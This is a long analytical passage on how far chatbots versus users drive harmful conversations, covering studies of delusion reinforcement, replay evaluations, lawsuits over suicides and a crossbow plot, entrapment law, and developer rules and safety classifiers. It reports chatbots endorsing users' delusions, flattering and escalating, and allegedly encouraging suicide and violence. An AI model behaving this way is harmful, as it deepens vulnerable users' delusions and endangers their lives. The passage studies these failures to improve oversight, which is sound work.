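Chatbots wrote 59,822 of the 87,499 messages that endorsed a delusion, or about two thirds. An assistant that judged a user by the amount of delusional talk in the history would mostly be judging the user by a chatbot's words. But these counts don't show whether the user or the chatbot led. Moore and colleagues found that chatbots were 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within three messages of a user doing so, but the user may have been answering an earlier declaration from the chatbot.

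### Four pathways

In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the user's influence from the chatbot's. They used one label, whether a message endorses a delusion, and measured how well earlier messages predict later ones. A delusional message from either side may make later delusional messages more likely from that side or the other, which gives four pathways: user to chatbot, chatbot to user, user to self and chatbot to itself.

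For the chatbot's reply number t in a conversation, the statistical model is

log-odds(t) = α + β₁ × z₁(t) + β₂ × z₂(t)

and each z follows the rule

z(t) = e^(−λ) × [z(t−1) + u(t)]

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds that the reply endorses a delusion, so adding 0.69 doubles the odds. The baseline is α. The two z terms are running totals of past influence, z₁ from the user and z₂ from the chatbot itself, and both start each conversation at zero. For the user's influence, u(t) is the number of delusional messages the user has sent since the chatbot's last reply. For the chatbot's influence on itself, u(t) is 1 if its last reply endorsed a delusion and 0 if it didn't. Each influence has its own λ, which sets how fast it fades, and its own β, which sets how much it counts. A matching pair of equations predicts the user's messages.

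Suppose nobody has written anything delusional. With the average baseline log-odds of −2.57, the chatbot's next reply has a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion. The user then sends one delusional message. For this pathway λ is 1.51, so the running total becomes e^(−1.51), or 0.22. Multiplying by the β of 5.68 adds 1.25 to the log-odds, which raises the chance to 21%. If neither side writes anything else delusional, the added 1.25 shrinks to 0.28 at the following reply and 0.06 at the one after, so the chance falls to 9% and then 7.5%.

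If the chatbot's first reply does endorse the delusion, this adds a second influence, which raises the log-odds that the next reply will endorse it by 0.95 and then loses only about a quarter of its strength per turn. The chances of endorsement in the next three replies are now 21%, 14% and 12%, even if neither side endorses the delusion again.

The table gives the estimates for all four pathways. The half-life is how many messages the influenced side sends before an influence fades by half. The first effect, calculated from the formula, is how much one delusional message adds to the log-odds that the next message on that pathway is delusional. The mean influence is the average push across the logs.

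| Pathway | β | Half-life (turns) | First effect | Mean influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 1.09 |

The first effect of a user's delusional message on the chatbot is only about a third larger than that of the chatbot's own previous reply. The difference is much smaller than their β values of 5.68 and 1.25 suggest, because the formula applies a full turn of decay before a message has any effect. The chatbot's reply has more influence in the long run because its effect fades more slowly. Summed over all later replies, it adds about 4.0 to the log-odds, compared with 1.6 for the user's message.

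Mehta and colleagues conclude that users cause sharp, brief increases in delusional talk, while chatbots keep it going. A mean influence of 1.09 almost triples the odds of a delusional reply. The chatbots' influence on themselves raised the odds more than sevenfold for about a quarter of their messages, while every other pathway did so for no more than 3.2% of messages. This looks like context pollution with far worse consequences than a bug in a chart.

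The means overstate the difference between chatbots and users. Users in these logs also persisted in delusions, though for somewhat less time than chatbots did. By the same sum, a user's delusional message adds about 3.0 to the log-odds of delusion in that user's later messages, compared with 4.0 for the chatbot. The means differ so much largely because chatbots endorsed delusions almost twice as often as users did. If chatbots had endorsed them only as often as users, their mean influence on themselves would have been roughly 0.6.

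### Whether the chatbots influenced the users

The flywheel would matter less if it had no effect on users, so Mehta and colleagues fitted a second model without the chatbot-to-user pathway. In this model, the chatbot can echo the user's delusions but can't affect them. It fitted the data worse, with χ² = 2988.49 and 3 degrees of freedom for the three removed parameters. If the pathway made no difference, χ² would exceed 7.8 only about 5% of the time.

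The result is not due to chance, but the statistic is so large partly because there is so much data. The logs contain about 181,000 user messages, and the pathway improves the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model predicts the labels, by less than 0.01 per message. Knowing what the chatbot wrote therefore improves the prediction of a typical user message only slightly, though it could matter a great deal at particular moments.

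If the influence is real, the chatbot's endorsements may have changed what the user believes. An assistant that finds several of its own endorsements in the conversation history then has reason to worry about the user's current state.

### What prediction leaves open

Mehta and colleagues' test uses Granger causality, which means that one series of events helps predict another beyond what the second series' own past can predict. They say this doesn't establish that one causes the other. For example, a user might have barely slept for three days. The lack of sleep affects the tone of their messages, but Gemini doesn't label those messages as delusional. The chatbot matches the tone and endorses a delusion, and the user soon does the same. The chatbot's message predicted the user's, but the lack of sleep may be a hidden confounder that caused both.

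The estimate of the chatbot's influence on itself has a similar problem, because a user can keep a delusion going without endorsing it. In one later test on this kind of log, a user wrote "Of course" and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro responded with a map of a mystical order called the Great Weave. A labeller would probably not count "Of course" as endorsing a delusion. If a chatbot keeps elaborating because the user keeps saying yes, the statistical model attributes some of the user's influence to the chatbot.

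The opposite mistake, attributing the chatbot's words to the user, is also possible. One of the 19 people asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into one conversation after another. The statistical model starts every conversation from zero and attributes each message to whoever sent it, so any delusion in the pasted text counts as the user's.

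The labels add further uncertainty. In the validation sample, the human majority judged about a third of the user messages that the labeller marked as delusional not to be delusional, but the statistical model treats every label as correct. The labeller also saw the three previous messages, so one delusional message may have made it more likely to label the next one delusional, which would look the same as influence in the results.

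All 19 people had severe experiences, and they or their relatives chose to share the logs. The sample leaves out people whose chatbot talked them out of an odd idea, and people who lost interest after a day. Mehta and colleagues also modelled only endorsements, so their results don't show whether a correction from the chatbot would have slowed the spiral. An experiment could answer that, but giving people delusions to run one would be unethical.

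### Whether it would have happened anyway

A rival view is that these users' delusions would have followed much the same course whatever the chatbot wrote. People have long had delusions about radio and television, and those technologies shaped what the delusions were about without necessarily causing them. Contradicting a delusion often doesn't help, so a more sceptical chatbot might have changed little. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), which discusses whether "AI psychosis" should be a separate diagnosis, describes a causal link as "yet to be established".

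In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, the researcher Hamilton Morrin replies that chatbots differ from earlier technologies because they hold a conversation and reinforce what the user believes. This difference is real, since a radio can't respond to its listener's beliefs, but it shows only how a chatbot could make a delusion worse, not that one did.

The χ² test rules out the simplest version of the rival view, in which the chatbot's messages add nothing to what the user's own labelled messages already predict. The user's unrecorded state could still drive both the user's and the chatbot's messages. The rival view also explains how a delusion starts more convincingly than how severe it gets. Mehta and colleagues point out that odd beliefs are fairly common, and that a delusion's clinical seriousness depends partly on how preoccupied and certain the person becomes. Someone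 could bring an odd belief to the chatbot and still be worse off for discussing it over thousands of messages.

### Simulated users

Researchers can rerun a simulated user with a different chatbot, which they can't do with a real person's life. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to simulate both the user and the chatbot. The simulated users had different degrees of paranoia and began by complaining that their team hadn't invited them to lunch. The chatbot played one of six characters, some of which encouraged the paranoia while others asked questions. Another copy of the model rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

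Across 300 ten-turn conversations in which GPT-4o-mini played both the user and the chatbot, each side's rating predicted the other's next rating. The coefficient was 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot. These effects are more balanced than the initial effects in the real logs, where the user's effect on the chatbot was more than twice the reverse, though the two scales aren't directly comparable. The balance may also come from using the same model in both roles. The study shows how GPT-4o-mini responds to paranoia in either role, but a worried person may be easier or harder to sway than a language model playing one.

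*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the ChatGPT website and through the API, the interface for developers. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user, starting from 14 opening messages. Research assistants copied the website messages by hand and graded 56 conversations of 20 turns each. On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and escalation, as GPT-5. Through the API, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much of this behaviour as it did on the website, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less.

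GPT-5's behaviour through the API also reversed within two months, under the same model name. Harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones by about ten to one in August 2025, but in October helpful ones outweighed harmful ones by about the same ratio.

There were few conversations, and the two human graders agreed only moderately. Still, the differences are so large that no single figure describes how much a chatbot contributes. The mean influence of 1.09 in the real logs largely reflects GPT-4o as OpenAI ran it when those 19 people were using it.

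### Replaying a conversation

A stronger method is to replay a real conversation with one side's turns changed and see what the model writes next. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) does part of this. It uses 589 stretches of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 users. At each user message, a model reads the original conversation up to that point and writes its own reply. A judge model scores the reply, but later tests leave it out and use the original conversation.

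The table shows how often replies contained the behaviour each test measured. The four behaviours were endorsing a delusion, claiming consciousness, claiming impossible abilities, and talking about mystical themes such as awakening.

| Who wrote the reply | Delusional behaviour |
|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% |

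Every model was given the same delusional history, and their results varied widely, which again suggests that training can reduce the influence of earlier replies. But the history was off-policy for every model except, in part, GPT-4o, and this may have weakened its influence.

GPT-4o's rerun score of 50.3% is a fairer baseline for a newer model than the score of the original replies. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies whose source was known, yet it did much better in the rerun. The researchers had picked these stretches of conversation because they contained the behaviour, so a rerun would probably contain less of it even if nothing else changed. The original chats may also have included stored memories and hidden instructions that the rerun lacked.

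GPT-5.4's delusional behaviour rose by about 4 percentage points for every 100 earlier messages the researchers added, even after they adjusted for how many of the chatbot's earlier replies had shown such behaviour. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) also studied the effect of history in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*. According to 404 Media, they tested models at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116 turns of a conversation about reality being a computer simulation. But lengthening a history adds both the user's and the model's words, so it can't show whose words caused any change.

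To find that out, researchers would need four versions of each history. The invented results below give the percentage of next replies that endorse the delusion.

| | User's messages as written | User's delusional messages made neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's replies as written | 60% | 30% |
| Chatbot's replies made sober | 20% | 10% |

Changing only the chatbot's replies lowers the figure by 40 points, and changing only the user's messages lowers it by 30. Changing both lowers it by 50, less than the 70 points the separate effects add up to, because the chatbot's replies do more harm when the user's delusional messages are also present. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes can be made would attribute 30 points to the chatbot's replies and 20 to the user's messages. But this is only a convention for dividing the overlap, and nothing in the model's behaviour shows that it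 is the right one.

A study like this would need many replies to each version, whereas *DelusionEval* collected only one per test. The replacement replies would have to match the originals in length and style, and the user's next message would still have to make sense after them. If a sober reply never mentions the Great Weave and the user then asks to see the map of it, the user seems to have raised the subject unprompted, so the test has also changed the evidence about the user. The researchers would also need the original model with its original instructions and memories, which usually only the company has. Privacy is another obstacle. *DelusionEval* used short stretches of conversation partly because it wasn't feasible to reliably remove personal details from longer ones.

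Even a perfect replay would measure only what influences the chatbot. The user's next message is already in the log, and no one can find out what that person would have written after a different reply.

The logs may contain some natural substitutes, because ChatGPT exports a conversation as a branching tree, with a new branch each time the user regenerates a reply or edits a message. Moore and colleagues kept one branch per conversation, but the other branches might show how the same person responded to two different replies at the same point. The comparison would be imperfect, because people tend to regenerate replies they dislike and have already read the first reply when they respond to the second.

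A change of model that users didn't choose, such as the switch from GPT-5.1 to newer models, might be better because OpenAI set the date for everyone. If users' delusional messages became rarer just after the switch, that would be evidence that the chatbot had been sustaining them, although some users may have written differently because they noticed the new model. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues) makes a cleaner comparison with nine simulated people. Each talks to three chatbots: one that regularly brings the conversation back to reality, one that gets a single safety instruction, and one with no intervention.

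### Why influence is not blame

Blame depends on what each party knew and could have done differently, and a measure of influence includes neither. If a replay study attributed 60% of a conversation's drift to the chatbot's replies, the chatbot's maker would not necessarily deserve 60% of the blame. A company may deserve serious blame for a small influence if it knew about the problem and could easily have fixed it. A user in the middle of a psychotic episode may be blameless even if they started the drift.

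A user who means harm can also have very little measured influence. If the chatbot agrees to the first request and then carries on by itself, most of what follows will count as the chatbot's influence on itself, even though the user got what they wanted.

The chatbot's influence on itself depends on how the company trained the model and how much of the conversation history the application sends back to it. Neither the user nor the model controls these factors, but the influence isn't a third party's contribution either.

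## How courts and companies divide responsibility for a harmful conversation

When someone dies or commits a crime after long conversations with a chatbot, a court may have to decide who is responsible. It has no replay study, just the transcript and whatever is known about the person's life outside it. The court has to distinguish causation, encouragement and intent, which can be hard to separate in a transcript. A chatbot causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If the person would have gone ahead anyway, the chatbot can have encouraged the harm without causing it. The person's intent is a separate question, and they may have formed it before they opened the app.

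### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, and that the number of flagged messages per week rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April.

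Adam's parents say he was the first to bring up suicide, while describing his anxiety. They say ChatGPT then discussed it with him for months, gave him dangerous information and advised him not to confide in his mother. They acknowledge that some replies suggested getting help, but call the crisis resources "perfunctory". Fortune (2025), reporting the same allegations, wrote that ChatGPT often offered no crisis resources.

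In a court filing that November, OpenAI argued that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back years before he first used it. It also blamed the harm on his misuse of the product.

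Both sides' figures could be correct. Chatbots usually write much longer messages than users do, and a reply that urges someone to call a crisis line may count as a mention of suicide. If each of 100 referrals mentioned suicide once, they would make up about 8% of the 1,275 mentions. The total doesn't show how many of the others were sympathetic or dangerous. The number of referrals is also hard to interpret, because the Raines allege that ChatGPT would suggest help and then continue with the subject.

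ChatGPT made about six in seven of these mentions, and those are not evidence of what Adam wanted. But according to the complaint, he told ChatGPT several times that he intended to end his life. When a user's own words are that clear, it makes little difference whether the assistant also wrongly counts its own replies as evidence. If the allegations are true, Adam's messages gave ChatGPT enough evidence, and it responded badly.

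Who introduced an idea does matter in one alleged exchange. The Raines say that ChatGPT named an innocent purpose that Adam might have for his questions, that he soon gave that purpose as his own, and that ChatGPT accepted it. Agreeing to an explanation that the assistant supplied is weak evidence of innocence, just as the tenant's "go on" is weak evidence of guilt, because a harmless user and a user in danger could both easily agree. The allegation also weakens OpenAI's argument about misuse, because it is harder to blame a user for a pretext that came from the product.

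### Where the lawsuits stand

No court has yet decided which account is right. The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Raine among a group of suits against OpenAI that one San Francisco judge will handle together. That judge, Ethan Schulman, appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The suits were still pending on 1 December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* appeared. By then the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

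A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was a defective product because it didn't perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) sets out this theory. Under it, a jury would judge the chatbot's design, so it wouldn't have to work out who steered each conversation. It would still have to decide whether the defect caused the death.

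In an earlier suit against another chatbot company, Character.AI, the judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The ruling allowed the case to continue but was not a finding that the company was at fault.

In one of the newer cases, it matters more who raised a subject. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT began introducing dark philosophical ideas unprompted after he mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. As with the Raine figures, the count would be more informative with a record of who used the words first and how the other responded.

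Some legal claims don't depend on who led the conversation. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed in October. The suits mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were not.

OpenAI makes a different argument about a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman suing the company alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's reply that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The company's legal responsibility may therefore depend on what it could have inferred about his intent from the chat. The 377 flagged messages in the Raine complaint are better evidence of what OpenAI could have known in that case than the count of mentions is, though the total doesn't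 separate Adam's messages from ChatGPT's.

### A plan older than the chatbot

An English court has sentenced a man whose chatbot encouraged his plan to kill the Queen. On Christmas Day 2021, police found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, and he told them he was there to kill her. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a companion he had created on the app Replika, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. Chail pleaded guilty, so the judge had to decide how far he was to blame.

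*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) quotes some of the messages. Chail told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked if it still loved him. He asked if it thought he was mad, and it said no. Three days before the attack, he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. In each case the idea was Chail's and the chatbot went along with it, the reverse of the tenant's conversation about locks. His messages are therefore good evidence of what he wanted, and Sarai's agreement adds no further evidence.

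One psychiatrist said that Chail, who was lonely and suicidal, would have been particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Another, whom the prosecution had instructed, thought the chatbot's agreement may have strengthened his intentions.

But the dates show that Sarai did not give him the idea. Chail came up with the plan early in 2021, and applied for police and military jobs partly to get closer to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December. Hilliard found that Chail had become psychotic by the day of the attack, but that he had thought of killing the Queen before he became ill and that his responsibility was "still significant".

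Sarai may also have helped to stop him. Earlier that month, it had told him that his purpose was to live. Chail said in a police interview that he remembered this while hiding in the grounds and gave himself up, and Hilliard accepted that account. A single figure for Sarai's influence would hide both its encouragement of the plan and its possible role in his decision to abandon it.

The judge sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, to begin in hospital. For the main offence, the judge reduced a term of six years and eight months by 14 months because of Chail's mental disorder, then reduced it further for the guilty plea. He made no separate reduction for the chatbot's encouragement. It counted only indirectly, because Chail's belief that he was reaching an angel through the app was part of the evidence that he was psychotic. The encouragement did not cast doubt on his intent either, since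 the defence accepted that he had meant to kill.

### Disposed before the first approach

In US law, entrapment is a defence for a person whom government agents induced to commit a crime. The decision closest to the problem of accepted offers is the Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. United States* (1992).

In 1984, Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, ordered two magazines with nude photographs of boys, which was legal at the time. The law changed within months, and postal inspectors then found his name on the bookseller's mailing list. From January 1985, two government agencies wrote to him in the name of five organisations and a pen pal, all invented. They sent him questionnaires about his tastes and letters condemning censorship. After 26 months, they offered him illegal sexual material involving children, and he ordered it. When agents searched his house, they found no such material beyond the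 1984 magazines and what the government had sent him. A jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction five to four.

The majority began from the rule that government agents may offer someone an opportunity to commit a crime but may not plant the wish to commit it in an innocent person's mind. If agents induced the crime, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant was disposed to commit it before they first approached him, which lawyers call predisposition.

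If agents simply offer to sell someone drugs and the person promptly buys them, the court wrote, the purchase "amply demonstrates" predisposition to commit the crime. If the agents had made Jacobson one plain offer and he had accepted at once, his entrapment defence probably would not have gone to the jury.

However, he placed his order after more than two years of letters, many of which suggested that he ought to be free to buy such things. The majority accepted that he was predisposed by May 1987, but the government had not proved that he would have been predisposed without its attention. The only evidence from before the first letter was the 1984 order, which was lawful and showed at most a general inclination. His answers to the questionnaires revealed his tastes, but the majority thought they hardly showed that he would break the law.

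Jacobson's order resembles the tenant's accepted offer, because people who weren't already willing to break the law might also have placed it after the same letters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 people on a mailing list are already willing to buy something illegal. The government makes all of them a plain offer, and 50 of the 100 accept, along with 10 of the others. The chance that someone who accepts was already willing is 83%. If the government first spends two years persuading everyone that the law is unjust, and 60 of the 100 then accept along with 594 of the others, that chance falls to 9%.

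The majority also thought the letters may have changed what Jacobson wanted, which the formula for the tenant doesn't account for. An assistant that has spent a long conversation making something harmful sound reasonable may likewise have changed what the user wants. Even if the user's yes reflects what they want now, it may be poor evidence of what they wanted when they arrived.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the four dissenters, noted that Jacobson had two chances to buy illegal material, took both, and each time wrote that he might order more. She argued that the Court should judge his disposition at the time the government first suggested a crime. The earlier letters suggested nothing illegal, and he could have thrown them away. If they counted, she warned, every defendant would claim that something an agent wrote beforehand had created the temptation.

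Her objection applies to assistants too, since almost any earlier reply might have made a subject more interesting. This is easier to deal with using probability theory than in court. No cut-off date is needed, because an earlier reply matters only as far as it made harmless people more likely to say yes. A passing remark about locks would barely raise that likelihood, while twenty messages praising burglary might raise it a lot.

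Some judges have preferred a different, "objective" test. As the online law library Chan Robles summarises it, the court disregards the defendant's predisposition and considers whether the agents' methods created a substantial risk that the person they tempted would commit the crime. This test would suit an audit of an assistant's replies better than a judgment about one user, because the court judges the offer instead of the person who accepted it.

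### Where the comparison fails

The entrapment defence exists to stop the government from creating crimes in order to punish them. Chail could not have used it in an American court, because Replika was a company's product and was not working for the state, and because he had formed his plan before he created his account. The defence might apply directly if police ran a sting through a chatbot. It has no role in the Raine case, where all seven counts are civil claims against a company.

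A refusal is also much less serious than a conviction. Prosecutors had to prove Jacobson's predisposition beyond reasonable doubt because he could have gone to prison. An assistant that declines a request withholds one answer, and it may be right to decline on far weaker evidence if the possible harm is great. In the earlier example, the tenant who asked unprompted how to open a lock had a 70% chance of being a would-be burglar, which is too low for a conviction but could reasonably justify a refusal.

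The two decisions also concern different times. The Supreme Court asked what Jacobson had been disposed to do in January 1985, because that determined whether he deserved punishment. An assistant has to consider what will happen if it helps now. The majority threw out Jacobson's conviction but did not suggest that he should have received the magazine. If an assistant has talked a user into wanting something dangerous, the assistant should still refuse to provide it, but it has no good reason to treat the user as someone who started the conversation intending harm.

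## What developers' rules and safety classifiers take from earlier replies

Companies that make AI assistants have to decide in advance what a model should do with its own earlier replies. They do this partly through published rules, which they also use in training, and partly through separate programs that check conversations as they happen. The rules are clearer about which messages a model must obey than about what it can infer from those messages about the user.

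### Authority and evidence

In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Its own fixed rules come first, followed by rules it can adjust, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and a set of weak defaults. The assistant's own messages are in the lowest level, "No Authority", along with tool outputs and any text the user quotes. So an assistant that writes "from now on I'll answer anything about locks" hasn't given itself an instruction.

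A message's authority determines whether the assistant should follow its instructions, while its value as evidence bears on what the assistant should believe. A message can have either without the other. A weather website can't give the assistant orders, but its forecast is a good reason to expect rain. A user's messages have authority even when the user is lying about being a locksmith. An assistant could therefore give its own remark about burglars no authority and still wrongly treat it as evidence that the tenant is a burglar.

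OpenAI also tells the model not to let lower-ranking content, "including its own previous messages", influence how it interprets higher-level principles. If the assistant has already explained too much about keyless opening, it shouldn't conclude that the policy allows such explanations. If it has refused, it shouldn't conclude that the policy is stricter than it is. A model that followed this rule would be less likely to persist in a bad refusal or a bad answer. But it could still grow more suspicious of the tenant, because the rule covers how the model interprets the policy, not how it judges what the tenant wants.

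OpenAI also has a rule for when it is unclear whether a user is following up or changing the subject. A new instruction can replace an earlier one, but in unclear cases the model should assume that the earlier context still matters if that is plausible, considering cues such as the time between messages. This makes sense for instructions, but it could prolong a mistake about intent. When the tenant goes on to ask which locks are the most secure, the assistant may interpret the new question in light of its own remark about burglars.

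Contextual cues or the user's history can also override the weak defaults without an explicit request. OpenAI's example is a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, which implicitly lifts the default against swearing. Suppose instead that the assistant starts talking like a pirate unprompted and the user carries on chatting. The history looks much the same, but the user never asked for pirate talk. The assistant's messages have no authority, so the default should still apply, and the model can get this right only if it keeps track of who started the pirate talk.

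### What changed in 2026

OpenAI revised its Model Spec twice in 2026. It describes the August revision as mostly clarifications, including some on how to handle false or unsupported premises. The revision of 29 October was larger. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says that models need to understand people's intentions as well as interpret their instructions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and wrote that the ranking of instructions remains "fundamentally unchanged".

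The October revision adds a part called "Consider context carefully". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as guidance on how conversations, memories and other "contextual evidence" should inform the model's view of what people intend and prefer. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) lists several of OpenAI's new rules about evidence. The model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and it shouldn't turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank.

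*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes one of the new examples in OpenAI's Model Spec. A user who once asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse now asks it to order a lava cake. The model should ask whether the user means to make an exception, rather than simply placing the order or flatly refusing. The old request is evidence of what the user wants, but it isn't conclusive.

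That example is fairly easy because the user made the old request. It would be harder if the assistant had proposed the ban on sweets and the user had only replied "sure". Mowshowitz complains that the answers to many of the new examples are too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

The distinction between what the user said and what the model inferred also doesn't cover the tenant's case. The tenant hadn't mentioned keyless opening, and the assistant hadn't inferred anything when it added that fact. Even a model that perfectly separates the user's statements from its own inferences needs a third category for what it said itself.

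OpenAI comes close to this in a passage about predicting what users would want if they thought longer. The model should not treat such a prediction as "a decision the user has already made", as Mowshowitz quotes it. The same principle would protect the tenant from an assistant that expects a request for burglary tips and responds as if the tenant had made one. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI concedes its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

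### Judgment instead of a rule

Anthropic, by contrast, generally prefers good judgment to strict rules in its constitution, which *Claude's new constitution* (22 January 2026) calls a crucial part of how the company trains its models. Anthropic grants that rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate, but argues that they can lead to bad results in situations their writers didn't foresee.

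Its guidance on good faith, unverified reasons and staying wary mostly concerns what users write, so it depends on Claude knowing who wrote what. If Claude mistook its own remark about burglars for the tenant's, the permission to stay wary, as in the knife example, would let that one mistake affect every later reply.

The constitution's higher standard for unrequested output should make Claude more careful before it volunteers a remark about burglars, but it doesn't help Claude interpret the user's "go on" afterward.

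Anthropic could add a rule that Claude must ignore its earlier replies when it judges a user, but this might teach Claude that it isn't responsible for those replies, which would be worse than the original problem. Anthropic believes that training a model on even a narrow behaviour can change how the model understands itself. For instance, a model that always had to recommend professional help might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

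Anthropic would rather have Claude understand its situation well enough to construct such rules itself. The reason for this rule is short enough to teach. The assistant didn't know what the tenant wanted when it made the remark, so the remark can't be evidence of it.

### Notes that outlast the conversation

The problem becomes harder when the model that judges the user can no longer see the original conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. They exist because a request that looks harmless in a new chat can be worrying given what the user wrote in the previous one.

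A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, and the work so far covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI keeps them "only for a limited time", but does not specify how long, and does not intend them as a general memory of the user. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the system should write a note and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

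OpenAI tested the notes along with other changes to its policies and training. Within a single long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across separate conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant, they improved by 39% and 52% respectively. The second pair of figures is better evidence of the notes' effect, because a model doesn't usually need a summary of a conversation it can still read.

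These gains are hard to interpret without the starting scores, because going from 10% to 15% and going from 60% to 90% are both 50% improvements. OpenAI also designed the test conversations to imitate high-risk situations, so a model could do well on them by becoming more cautious in general. To check for this, the company compared replies in ordinary chats with and without the notes and found that users had no meaningful preference. That result is reassuring about most users, but a seriously mistaken note would affect very few ordinary chats, so an average over all of them could easily hide the harm to the people affected.

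OpenAI also scored the notes themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality average doesn't show how serious the errors were, which matters a lot to the user. If the scale starts at 1, about two thirds of the notes could have been slightly off, or one in six could have been completely wrong, with the rest perfect in either case.

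Even notes with a perfect factuality score might not show whether the user or the assistant raised a topic. For example, a checker could reasonably give full marks to a note about the tenant that reads "conversation covered ways to open locks without a key", since every word is true. A fuller note would read "assistant mentioned keyless opening unprompted; user replied 'go on'". OpenAI has not explained whether its notes separate the user's words from the assistant's.

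The wording of a note about an earlier exchange could matter a lot. In the lock example, the probability of a planned burglary was 19.1% after an accepted offer and 70.3% after an unprompted request. A note that records the accepted offer as "user asked how to open locks without a key" raises the later model's estimate from 19.1% to 70.3%. That model has no transcript to check the note against, and the tenant can't correct the note because they have never seen it.

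The same error can also make an assistant not cautious enough. The Raine family alleges that ChatGPT suggested an innocent purpose for Adam's questions and that he then repeated it. A note saying that the user had explained his purpose would make the next model less cautious, even though the explanation came from the previous model. This is probably the more serious of the two mistakes in a system meant to identify people in danger.

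The personal agents that Chen and colleagues tested made errors of this kind when they stored ignored proposals. OpenAI's safety notes come from a more specialised model and may well contain fewer of these errors. The simplest way to find out would be to score the notes on attribution separately from factuality.

### What a classifier reads

A safety classifier doesn't have to take part in the conversation, so its designers can choose what it reads. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that most existing safety systems assess a user's message or a model's reply in isolation. Some newer monitors read all of the user's messages but leave out the replies, and others classify a complete conversation as a whole. The table applies the main options to the tenant's conversation, once the assistant has drafted its full explanation.

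| What the classifier reads | What it finds in the tenant's case | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user's latest message | "Go on" | It can't tell what the tenant agreed to |
| The drafted reply | An explanation of keyless opening | It can't tell who raised the subject or what earlier replies gave away |
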